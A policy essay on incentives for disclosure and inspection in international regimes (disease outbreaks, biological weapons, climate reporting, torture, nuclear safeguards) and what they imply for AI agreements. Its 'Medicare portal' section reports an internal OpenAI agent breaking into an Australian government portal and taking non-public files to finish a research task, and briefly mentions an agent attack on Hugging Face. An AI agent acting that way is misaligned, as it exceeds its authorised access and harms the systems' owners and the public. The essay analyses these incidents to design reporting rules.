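The best evidence that incentives affect reporting comes from meningitis outbreaks. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied 54 African countries across two policy changes. After an outbreak in Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated from 1988 and gave special attention to travellers from countries with the disease. The vaccine cost about $55, so reporting cases could make the pilgrimage more difficult for a country's citizens. From 1996, an international scheme supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that reported an epidemic.

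Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by 5.0 percentage points a year under the Saudi rules and rose by 6.2 points a year once countries could get vaccine by reporting cases. Reporting of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar swings. The fall was largest outside the "meningitis belt", the countries with a history of big epidemics, because a country with few past cases could more plausibly claim to have none. The standard reporting method that came with the vaccine scheme explains only part of the recovery, because better methods should have helped most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it.

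### How detection makes silence costly

Ge uses a small model to explain why the WHO's power to publish should change what governments do. A government has a severe outbreak and chooses whether to report it. If the outside world learns of it, other states send aid m and impose travel and trade bans b, each measured from 0 to 1. The government's loss is then

(1 − m) + b

where 1 − m is the damage that aid does not prevent. If nobody learns of the outbreak, the government gets no aid and faces no bans, so it loses 1.

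The response depends on how closely the country is tied to the powerful states that send the aid and impose the bans. Ge calls this integration, α, from 0 to 1. Those states choose

m = (1 + α)/γ and b = (1 − α)/λ

where γ and λ stand for how expensive aid and bans are to them. They help a well-connected country more and ban it less, because bans on it would disrupt their own economies.

Suppose γ is 4 and λ is 2. A well-connected country with α = 0.8 receives aid of 0.45 and bans of 0.1. It loses 0.65 if it reports and 1 if it hides the outbreak, so it reports. An isolated country with α = 0.2 receives aid of 0.3 and bans of 0.4. It loses 1.1 if it reports, so it stays silent.

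If the WHO can detect the outbreak and publish without consent, the isolated country will face the same aid and bans whether it reports or not. Staying silent also does some damage to its reputation, so it does better to report first. The threat of publication works even if the WHO rarely carries it out, but only if the WHO can detect outbreaks. Ge assumes that it always can.

To test the prediction, Ge collected 2,874 outbreak notices from the WHO's website and totalled them by year for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019. Ge measured isolation as the distance between a country's votes in the UN General Assembly and those of the United States. After the reform began in 2005, the number of notices covering countries further from the United States rose relative to the number covering closer countries. Each extra point of distance was associated with a rise of about 8 per cent in the simplest analysis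 and 38 per cent in one that let every country follow its own trend (both calculated on the number of notices plus one). The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size. Distance from China or Russia made no such difference, which fits the theory if the bans governments feared were those of Western states.

A count of notices is an imperfect measure of honesty, since a country with more disease will also appear more often. Ge checked for this using a separate database of outbreaks and still found the effect. The results for regime type were mixed, so a government's isolation is a better predictor than autocracy of whether the threat of publication affected it.

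*Scared to Share* (Carnegie and Carson, 2023) argues instead that international bodies would get more information if they let states disclose it in confidence, because states fear what others will do with it. This argument and the case for publicity can both be right, in different circumstances. If outsiders are likely to discover an incident, the threat of publication encourages the government to report it first. If only the government can know about the incident, that threat has no effect, but a promise of confidentiality removes one reason for silence.

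### What a free press contributes

Outsiders often learn of an outbreak from journalists or doctors before any government reports it. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014) measured the time from the first record of an outbreak to the first public report for 318 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. Delays were shorter where the press was freer and where more people used the internet. The expected delay was more than a month in a country with no internet users and one day in a country where 75% of people were online.

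They also report that China's expected delay fell from 13.3 days in 2003 to 5.7 days in 2009, and suggest that scrutiny after SARS may have helped. But these figures are predictions based on a country's press freedom, internet use, health spending and mobile phones. Millions of Chinese people went online in those years, which would have lowered the prediction even if officials had behaved as before.

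Tsai and colleagues compared the WHO's notices with ProMED, an independent email service that publishes reports from doctors and the media without official clearance. For 322 matched reports of avian and H1N1 influenza from 2003 to mid-2009, ProMED was 4.09 days faster on average. Its lead was longer in free countries, where the odds of a gap of more than three days were about ten times those in unfree countries, though the margin of error runs from less than 2 to 65 times.

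Free countries probably look slow in that result because news gets out quickly there while officials still follow their procedures, whereas in unfree countries the public and the WHO both wait for the government. Civil liberties shorten how long it takes outsiders to find out, but they do not necessarily make a health ministry faster. For AI, the equivalents of a free press would be security researchers, company employees who can speak without losing their jobs, and the owners of the systems that an AI agent enters.

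### Declarations about biology

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year through declarations they call confidence-building measures, which are due on 15 April. The declarations at first covered four areas, including laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 the parties added biological defence programmes, related laws, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes.

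A record 113 of the 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (about 60 per cent) submitted their declaration forms in one recent year, according to a background document by the convention's Implementation Support Unit (2025), the small UN office that collects them. By 12 September 2025, 108 parties had submitted that year's forms. The unit does not break these figures down by regime type, but it lists the 19 parties in the Middle East and North Africa, few of which are democracies. Twelve of them (63 per cent) had submitted by the same date, compared with 57 per cent of all parties. The twelve included Iran, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, so autocracy does not prevent a state from submitting the forms.

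The same states volunteered far less information about their own compliance with the convention. Among them, only Qatar and Saudi Arabia provided a compliance report at its 2022 review conference.

The number of declarations is a poor guide to how complete and truthful they are. Nobody has had the authority to check them since talks on an inspection protocol failed in 2001. The Soviet Union submitted declarations from 1987 while it ran a vast biological weapons programme under the cover of civilian institutes. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists several problems with the system, including low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, and the many governments that keep their forms from the public. A declaration can still give a suspicious state specific statements to compare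 with intelligence.

### Declarations about climate

The Paris Agreement on climate change requires every party to submit a transparency report every two years on its emissions and its progress towards its climate targets. Outside experts then examine the report. The first reports were due at the end of 2024.

*Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius 2025) records that 105 parties had submitted a report by 27 February 2025 and 90 had not. All 43 members of Annex I, the climate convention's list of industrialised countries and former Soviet-bloc states, had reported, including Russia, Belarus and the European Union itself. About 41 per cent of the other 152 parties had done so. China submitted its report on time and India did not, the opposite of what we would expect if democracy determined who reports. Wealth and long practice matter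 more, since Annex I members have filed detailed emission inventories for decades. The rules also let the least developed countries and small island states submit at their discretion.

Coverage looks better when weighted by emissions. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) covers just over 100 reports, from countries that produced about 75 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. A reporting clause for AI compute could similarly work with few parties, provided the right ones took part. But in mid-2026, with the second round due on 31 December, the agreement's compliance committee was still concerned about a "significant number" of missing reports, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026).

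Parties also present their reports to one another and answer questions. UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026) says that 37 countries did so in June 2026, the most so far. Another 37 were scheduled for November, which would leave 108 parties yet to present for the first time.

### Do democracies disclose more, and does practice help?

Democracies appear to release more of some kinds of data. The political scientists James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland (2011) found that democracies left fewer gaps in the economic statistics that the World Bank collects, even after allowing for income. These statistics help voters judge a government, so an elected government has more difficulty withholding them. A list of military laboratories or large data centres does not have the same domestic audience.

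Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons (2015) graded the reports that governments send to the UN committee on torture. More democratic governments wrote better reports, and new democracies did especially well, perhaps because they were describing their predecessors' abuses. Creamer and Simmons later found that rights improved in states that went through more rounds of reporting and review. Governments that keep reporting may be the ones already improving, so reporting and review probably explain only part of the improvement.

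The Paris system is too new to show whether practice improves its reports, and the biological declarations are still unreliable after decades of practice. Members of the torture committee read each report, question the government and ask again a few years later, whereas the biological declarations go to a unit of three or four people with no mandate to question anyone.

### The Medicare portal

In 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked some of the safeguards in its public products, to research medical spending. The agent could not get the data it was looking for from an Australian health institute, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and obtained both public and non-public files.

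The incident happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. The chronology in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, just under 83 days after the incident, OpenAI emailed the Australian agency that runs the portal.

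The email went to an inbox for tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator heard of it nine days after it arrived. The government announced the breach on 24 September.

An example clause would require developers to review what their agents do on outside systems within 7 days and to report any break-in to their own government within 3 days of finding it. That government would have to tell the affected state within 1 day. The affected state would have to keep a contact point open around the clock and inform its national coordinator within 1 day.

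| Stage | Who was responsible | Actual time | Limit under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to its discovery | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | 7 days |
| From discovery to notice in Australia | OpenAI, and the US government under the clause | At least 29 days | 4 days |
| From notice to the national coordinator | Australia | 9 days | 1 day |
| Total | | 92 days | 12 days |

A reporting deadline alone, however short, would not have reduced the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August. If OpenAI and the US government had met the two deadlines that follow discovery, Australia would have heard on 16 August, 25 days sooner than it did. With California's 15-day limit in place of the 3-day one, it would have heard 13 days sooner. The duty to look would have saved up to 47 days by itself. A clause that starts the clock only when the company "becomes aware" therefore rewards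 a company for not looking.

The clause also needs to cover incidents that cause little damage. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Nobody died and no critical service stopped, so a rule limited to serious harm would probably not have applied. Under such a rule, the responsible party could have stayed silent without breaking it, as with the ruthenium cloud. A safer trigger would be unauthorised entry into a system in another country, however little damage follows. The number of reports would rise, and governments would need a short form for minor cases.

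The home state's duty matters most when its interests and the company's coincide. The US government might prefer not to tell a foreign government that an American company had broken into its systems, particularly one already considering stricter AI laws. The clause could reduce this risk by requiring the company to notify the affected state directly and send its own government a copy. The nuclear convention already lets a party warn others itself or through the IAEA. A two-party arrangement such as the incident channel between the United States and China would not have reached the Australian government.

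Australia did not detect the break-in itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticising OpenAI's delay and promising to investigate why government systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI found it during a review it began after its agents' publicised attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

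A simple calculation shows why the lack of detection matters. Suppose a company or government expects a loss of 10, from lost business and embarrassment, if it reports an incident honestly, and a loss of 15 if it stays silent and is found out. Staying silent then has the lower expected loss unless the chance of exposure exceeds two-thirds. For a quiet intrusion into an old statistics portal, the chance was probably far lower. If the clause protected prompt reporters from fines and kept technical details confidential, the loss from reporting might fall to 6, and a chance of exposure above 40 per cent would be enough to favour reporting. Affected states could raise that chance by keeping better logs of automated visitors to their systems, without inspecting anything on the developer's territory.

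## Domestic institutions: regime type, ratification and the firms to be inspected

Legislatures, courts, intelligence agencies and the companies that inspectors would visit can block or weaken an inspection clause that a leader wants to accept. The powers of these groups vary by country, which could explain why two governments with similar rivals and secrets make different choices.

Researchers disagree about whether democracies are more likely to accept these clauses. Some expect democracies to tolerate outside scrutiny because courts, journalists and opposition parties already expose much of what they do. Others expect democracies to hesitate because their courts would enforce whatever they sign, while a dictator can sign a treaty and ignore it.

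### Votes on arms control

In 2025 Tobias Risse published the first global statistical study of whether democracies support arms control more than other states do. He used UN General Assembly votes from 1994 to 2016, hand-coding 1,178 resolutions and recording their sponsors. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, states that were more democratic gave more support to limits on conventional weapons, whoever proposed them. Democracy made no overall difference to support for nuclear resolutions, but democracies tended to support those sponsored by other democracies and were less favourable to those from non-democracies.

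Risse attributes the nuclear result to selective trust among democracies, but alliances could produce the same pattern. Many democracies rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence, and many disarmament resolutions come from non-aligned states that want those weapons abolished. Voters also have little say over nuclear weapons, and *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* calls nuclear-armed democracies "restricted" because democratic processes can't reach this part of the state's activities. That could explain why democracy makes no overall difference, though not why the sponsor matters. If governments come to treat military AI as secretively as nuclear weapons, a Chinese proposal would probably win more votes from democracies if a few of them co-sponsored it.

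Strategic circumstances affect these votes too. Risse's *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* (2025) finds that a rivalry with a major power lowers a state's support for arms control, but only if the state is not a major power itself.

A vote in the General Assembly commits a government to very little, since most resolutions are non-binding and no inspections follow. Brazil and Egypt belong to a group that sponsors nuclear disarmament resolutions every year, yet neither has brought an Additional Protocol into force. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) notes that the recognised nuclear powers have repeatedly urged every state to adopt the Protocol. They are themselves exempt from the comprehensive safeguards that other parties must accept.

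### Why dictatorships sign the convention against torture

The Convention against Torture forbids something many dictators do, so it is a good test of whether they sign treaties they intend to break. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) found in *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* that 74 of 129 autocratic regimes did not sign it between 1985 and 1996. If anything, those that signed had worse records beforehand. They were about 15 per cent more likely than the others to have the worst score for torture, although other researchers using different measures found no difference.

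Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, attributes this to how dictators share power. A dictator who bans all opposition parties faces little open dissent, so he tortures less and has nobody to placate with a treaty. If he allows several parties, some activists go further than he will tolerate, and he has them tortured. The parties also have enough influence to demand concessions, and signing the convention is a small one.

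In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue that a dictator who signs the convention and continues to torture is threatening his opponents. The convention lets other countries prosecute torturers, which makes exile more dangerous for him if he loses power, so signing shows that he will do whatever it takes to stay in office. Opposition activity does fall after signature. The 2012 paper predicts that about 15 in 100 autocrats who had ratified none of 20 human rights treaties would lose office in their fifth year, against 9 in 100 of those who had ratified half. Hollyer and Rosendorff concede that the toughest dictators may simply be more likely both to sign and to stay in power.

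Neither explanation applies easily to AI. Opposition parties in dictatorships rarely campaign for inspections of data centres, and a ruler who hides a training run does not risk prison in the way a torturer does. But both suggest that a dictatorship may sign a treaty to influence people at home, in which case the other signatories can infer little from its signature about its intentions towards them.

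Courts affect how much a signature costs. Powell and Staton, in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, model a government that decides whether to ratify the convention and whether to torture. In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, the government starts with 1 and loses 0.25 in reputation if it stays outside the treaty, so it keeps 0.75 if it stays out and tortures. If it ratifies and tortures, it keeps the whole 1 unless a court convicts it, in which case it loses everything and the same 0.25 in reputation. If the chance of conviction is q, it can expect

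1 − 1.25q

which is more than 0.75 as long as q is below 0.2. A government with weak courts therefore does best to ratify and torture. Stronger courts force it to choose between ratifying and stopping, or staying out and continuing, and the choice depends on how dangerous it considers its opponents.

Data from 1987 to 2000 support the first half of this argument. On one measure of court effectiveness, the probability that a state had fully ratified and also tortured systematically was 63 per cent with weak courts and 44 per cent with strong ones, but on another measure it dropped only from 24 to 22 per cent. The evidence that strong courts discourage ratification is much weaker, since only one of five measures showed a clear effect. Democracies were more likely than autocracies to ratify without reservations, which counts against the view that they hesitate. But they did not necessarily comply,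 since 78 per cent of those that ratified had at least one reported case of torture in the same year.

*Divergent Incentives for Dictators* applies similar reasoning within dictatorships, where opposition parties encourage a ruler to sign and effective courts discourage him. The political scientist Beth Simmons found that human rights treaties do the most good in countries moving towards democracy, where citizens have something to demand and some freedom to sue and protest. Hollyer and Rosendorff accept her finding but stress that the improvements were small.

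The convention's committee can open an inquiry into systematic torture and, with the government's agreement, visit the country. A state may opt out of this procedure when it joins. China and Saudi Arabia accepted the ban on torture but opted out of the inquiries, even though any visit would have required their consent. Ratifying the convention is therefore weak evidence that a state would admit AI inspectors.

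### Leaders who answer to other members of the regime

Dictators differ in how much they must answer to colleagues. Jessica Weeks (2008) examined whether this affects the credibility of their threats in military disputes. A threat is more credible if the leader would be punished at home for backing down, and many scholars had assumed that this could happen only in democracies.

Weeks argued that members of a ruling party or junta can do so too, if the leader does not personally control the secret police and their own careers would survive his fall. Foreign governments must also be able to see that he is vulnerable. The Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev in 1964 after the plotters secured the KGB's cooperation, and nearly all the other top officials kept their jobs. Argentina's junta removed three leaders between 1976 and 1983. Weeks found that democracies signalled their resolve no better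 than most kinds of autocracy, though threats from personal dictatorships, some monarchies and unstable regimes carried less weight.

If the same holds for promises, other states can trust a collective leadership more than a personal ruler. China has moved towards personal rule since it abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping has dismissed many senior generals. His colleagues would therefore find it harder to punish him for breaking an AI agreement, so other states would need more verification. Although a personal ruler's consent would be harder to trust, he may find it easier to give because fewer people can stop him.

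Institutions other than the executive can obstruct inspections even in a non-democratic state. In December 2020 Iran's parliament ordered President Hassan Rouhani's government, against its wishes, to stop applying the Additional Protocol if sanctions continued. After the attacks of June 2025, a new law allowed inspections only with the approval of the Supreme National Security Council.

A new leader does not always accept inspections that a predecessor refused. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) suggested that half a dozen states with nuclear assets might not accept the Protocol without a change in leadership. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have all changed leaders several times since, but none had a Protocol in force at the start of 2025, so their objections are evidently shared by more than one leader.

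### The American Senate, search warrants and security exclusions

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Neither party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so presidents need votes from the other party.

According to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), President Obama waited until after the November 2010 elections to seek a Senate vote on New START, which gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support the treaty. His administration had also promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. The treaty passed by 71 votes to 26, four more than two-thirds of the full Senate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had won only 48 votes in 1999. Any successor to New START would need a new vote.

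A US president can bypass the Senate by making a political commitment instead of a treaty. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* calls binding treaties the hardest agreements to achieve and notes that ratification was difficult even in the "golden age" of arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, and the next president left it without needing anyone's consent. Such a commitment could cover incident reports between governments, but it could not by itself give foreign inspectors a right to enter a private data centre.

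That right also has to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to admit them. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required an administrative warrant for routine inspections of private sites whose owners refuse entry, and a criminal search warrant for challenge inspections of such sites. An administrative warrant requires little more than a neutral inspection plan, but a judge must find probable cause to issue a criminal one. A foreign government's accusation might not meet that standard, especially if it rests on intelligence that the accuser won't reveal.

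Congress could require large AI data centres to accept inspections as a condition of a licence. Courts already allow inspections without a warrant in a few heavily regulated industries, such as mining and firearms dealing, but they might not extend this exception to AI. Companies can always consent to inspections. The Constitution is therefore less of an obstacle to scheduled inspections than to inspections prompted by suspicion.

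National security exclusions limit what the IAEA can inspect in the United States. The country signed its Additional Protocol in 1998, but the Senate approved it only in 2004 and it took effect in 2009. The protocol lets the US government deny inspectors access to activities of direct national security significance and to related places and information. The government alone decides what qualifies. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States did not have to accept inspections. It first offered its civilian plants for inspection partly to assure other countries that safeguards would not put their industries at a disadvantage. Inspections there can reassure competitors, but they can't establish whether the United States is building nuclear weapons, which is already public knowledge.

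A similar exclusion would do more damage in an AI agreement, because the same companies and buildings may serve both commercial and military customers. Suppose a company has 500,000 chips spread equally across ten data centres and uses 25,000 of them for classified work. An exclusion for only those chips leaves 95 per cent open to inspection. If the exclusion instead covers every building where classified work takes place, and all ten do some, inspectors can examine none of the chips. Negotiators could limit the exclusion by requiring governments to declare how many chips it covers and keep them in separate buildings.

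The Senate used the same approach for the torture convention. In *Shopping for international human rights conventions*, Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse describe the American ratification of 1994 as reaffirming the existing constitutional ban on "cruel and unusual" punishments. An AI clause will win 67 votes more easily if it commits the United States to what its law already requires, but it will then change little in American practice.

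### Drug companies, chemical companies and the protocol of 2001

From 1995, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said that no redrafting would make the approach acceptable. It argued that the protocol would fail to catch violators and would expose American biological defences and commercial secrets.

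American drug companies had opposed the routine visits. Their most valuable secrets can include a strain of microbe or the conditions for growing it, and an inspector might carry the strain away on a swab. They also feared that a mistaken accusation of weapons work would ruin a company's reputation. They were more willing to accept investigations of specific allegations, under strict rules.

American chemical companies, by contrast, had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. They advised the negotiators, hosted trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that have not joined it, and the industry estimated this could cost it up to $600 million a year in exports. The trial inspections had also given the companies a chance to shape procedures that protected their secrets.

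| | Chemical companies | Drug companies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors would check | Particular chemicals and equipment | Whether work with microbes is peaceful | Numbers of chips, or what the chips compute |
| Most sensitive secrets | Production processes | Microbe strains and growing conditions | Trained models and training methods |
| Commercial loss if the state stays out | Lost exports | Little or none | Depends on the agreement |
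| Position | In favour | Against routine visits | Probably divided |

Industry opposition probably didn't decide the outcome in 2001 by itself. Britain, Germany and Switzerland had large drug companies too, and their governments supported the protocol. The US government also had secret work of its own. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials called this work defensive, but the government had left it out of its annual declarations under the convention. Some agencies wanted to avoid visits anyway, and officials could cite the companies' objections as a more presentable reason to refuse them.

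### What counts as adequate verification

American opponents of a treaty often say that nobody can verify it adequately. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argued that "adequate" verification is a political settlement, because no technical fact determines how much uncertainty a country should accept. People who distrust the other side, or dislike arms control altogether, demand more certainty from the same inspections than people who fear an arms race.

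The Nixon administration's standard was "adequate" verification, and the Reagan administration said it would insist on "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, then defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. That definition was close to what Nixon's officials had meant by "adequate", and it still left senators to argue about which violations were significant.

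Suppose experts agree that inspectors would detect 70 per cent of forbidden AI training runs. One senator rejects the treaty because inspectors would miss the other 30 per cent. Another supports it because American intelligence on its own would detect only 40 per cent. Better measurements won't settle their disagreement, since they already accept the same numbers.

Gallagher's argument has limits. Inspectors who can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one are inadequate under any standard, and better instruments have sometimes changed minds. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, describe joint American and Soviet experiments that changed both governments' conclusions about how well their equipment could measure nuclear tests. They also warn that domestic pressure for more transparency than an agreement needs can destroy it, because the other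 side has to accept the additional exposure. A proposal in War on the Rocks would have the states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. For an AI treaty, the US president could bring Republican and Democratic senators into that discussion before the text is final, while the inspection terms can still be changed to address their doubts.

### Party control, security agencies and informants in China

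China's leaders do not have to win over an opposition party, and the national legislature does not reject treaties the leadership supports. The obstacles lie within the party and the state.

Chinese regulators answer to the same party leadership as many of the organisations they supervise. A regulator will hesitate to punish a company the leadership favours, but it can act abruptly once the leadership changes its mind. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. An AI treaty that requires every party to have an independent regulator would therefore require something China's political system does not provide.

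Local governments can also undermine national rules. When China's central government began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in industrial provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local factories. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton yarn into the monitors. Enforcement improved after the central government sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities. Local officials who see an AI laboratory as their city's main source of growth and prestige would have similar reasons to shield it. Foreign inspectors may therefore need the central government's help to reach a site, even after that government has consented to the inspection.

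Security agencies have strong grounds to refuse foreign access. Chinese law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or enforcement agencies without official approval, and a 2023 revision extended the espionage law to more kinds of documents and data. Egel and Vaynman note that Soviet leaders also had a domestic motive for secrecy, since they feared openness would make their own citizens doubt the system's authority. Chinese leaders may have the same fear about reports on AI accidents.

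A dispute over company audits suggests how Beijing might settle such objections. For years China kept the American audit regulator from inspecting the accountants of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets. A 2020 US law put these companies at risk of removal from American stock exchanges. In August 2022 five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave New York. Two weeks later China agreed to give the inspectors access, and they examined audit papers in Hong Kong that autumn. Beijing appears to have withdrawn its most sensitive companies and then opened the rest. It might well do the same with AI, moving secret work to state laboratories before admitting inspectors to commercial data centres.

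Inspectors would learn less from talking to staff in China than in the United States. The Chinese government rewards employees who report safety hazards to the authorities, but someone who tells a foreigner may be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang after he warned colleagues about the new pneumonia. An American on a classified project also risks prison for talking to foreign inspectors. The difference between the countries is greatest in commercial laboratories, where American employees can more safely go to a journalist or a lawyer.

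### China's nuclear regulator

Civil nuclear power is the best Chinese precedent for competent oversight without full independence. The National Nuclear Safety Administration belongs to the environment ministry, and a separate authority deals with the IAEA. The party controls both bodies. IAEA-organised teams of foreign regulators reviewed the safety agency in 2010 and its progress in 2016. China has run nuclear power stations since 1991 without a known serious accident.

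Several conditions made this possible. A few large state-owned companies operate China's nuclear plants, so the regulator has a manageable number of sites to supervise. China also bought reactors from France, Russia, Canada and the United States, whose engineers brought foreign standards. Above all, the leadership wanted nuclear power to expand and knew that one disaster could end the programme. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the leadership stopped approving new plants and ordered inspections of existing ones.

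Leaking fuel rods in a reactor at the Taishan nuclear power station tested the system in 2021. CNN reported that Framatome, the French company that had helped build the plant, had warned the US government of a possible radiological threat. Framatome also claimed that the Chinese regulator was raising permitted radiation limits outside the plant to keep it running. The regulator denied this and said that about five of more than 60,000 rods were damaged and that no radiation had escaped. The operator shut the reactor down six weeks after the report. China had disclosed little until a foreign partner gave a warning, but its regulator then gave specific figures.

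China also stopped publishing its voluntary annual declaration of civilian plutonium after 2017. At the time, it was building plants that could produce much more of the material, and its civilian stocks were becoming more relevant to its arsenal.

This precedent supports audits of AI safety more than limits on training. The nuclear regulator prevents accidents that the leadership fears, whereas a training limit would hold back a technology the leadership wants. AI developers also outnumber reactor operators, and many are private. A treaty could still use parts of the nuclear model, such as requiring a competent national regulator, inviting foreign reviews and letting international staff work beside local officials under the name of technical assistance. The reviews should test what the regulator can do rather than whether it is independent on paper.

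### What AI companies would resist or welcome

AI companies would probably resist any access that might let a competitor copy a model or learn how it was trained. A finished model fits on a few storage devices, so one theft could give away work that cost billions of dollars. Counting chips would reveal much less, though competitors could learn how much computing capacity a company has. Cloud companies would also object that inspectors might see their customers' data. All of these companies would worry that an inspector could later take a job with a rival, and they might ask for a ban on such moves.

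Incident reports create a legal risk for companies, because a customer or shareholder could use an honest report against them in court. Companies would want governments to keep reports confidential and promise not to punish those who file them. Confidentiality is easier to justify, because a company that escapes all liability by reporting has less reason to prevent the next incident. A clause could instead bar the report itself from being used as evidence while allowing victims to prove the harm by other means.

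Training limits directly threaten AI companies' revenue, and chipmakers would lose sales too. A company that dislikes a limit may object to the inspections instead, because protecting trade secrets sounds better than protecting profits. Negotiators can test the objection by offering a sealed device that reports only whether the company complied. If the company still objects, secrecy was probably not its main concern.

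Companies have reasons to welcome some clauses. A developer that wants to spend longer on safety tests may fear losing customers to a less careful rival, and inspections could assure it that the rival is also waiting. An audit that many countries recognise could replace several national ones. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily. A cost of $20 million a year is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. A large developer may therefore support an expensive clause partly because it keeps smaller competitors out.

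Chinese companies have less freedom to oppose their government in public, but they can lobby ministries and enlist local officials. Those that earn money abroad might favour inspections that protect their access to foreign customers, as the companies listed in New York had reason to do. A laboratory that works only for the Chinese state would get no similar benefit.

The chemical industry's experience suggests starting with trial inspections at a few volunteer data centres before governments settle the text of an agreement. Companies could then show which procedures expose secrets, and negotiators could fix those procedures while the companies' support still matters to the Senate vote.

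## Legitimacy, benefits and pressure

Most governments have no frontier AI company to lobby them and no data centre that a rival would ask to inspect, but they would still have to decide whether to accept clauses written mainly by the United States and China. The two leading countries would need the others to consent, because a developer forced to stop work in one country could move its chips to any country outside the agreement.

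A body has legitimacy with a government if that government accepts its right to decide, even when a decision goes against it. A government may sign an agreement for this reason, or because it was threatened or paid, so a signature alone doesn't show legitimacy. Complaints about legitimacy are mostly about who wrote the rules, whether they bind everyone alike, and who inspects. A body can do badly on one of these and still get governments to consent. For example, most governments had no part in writing FATF's financial standards but follow them because refusing is expensive.

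### The quarrel over nuclear safeguards

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It allows the five members that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep nuclear weapons. All other members must renounce them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, the treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its members to negotiate on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

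Brazil and Argentina both considered the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and did not join until the 1990s, according to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018), published by ABACC, their joint inspection agency. Since joining, they have refused the Additional Protocol, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that slow disarmament is a main reason for their hesitation over new commitments. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament.

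Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 but objects that Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, never joined. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent and also called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Egypt regards that call as part of the deal that made the treaty permanent, but no such zone exists.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its foreign policy adviser Jaswant Singh called the treaty system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, a few months after India tested five nuclear devices.

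Sceptics think these states appeal to "fairness" to keep their options open, and all four have given grounds for that suspicion. Argentina and Brazil each built an enrichment plant in secret. Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and in 2004 it hid its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors behind screens, citing commercial secrets. The IAEA reported in 2005 that Egypt had carried out small nuclear experiments without declaring them. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. But a government can sincerely resent a rule and also want to keep its options open, so a suspicious nuclear programme does not prove that its complaint is false.

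### Telling a grievance from a pretext

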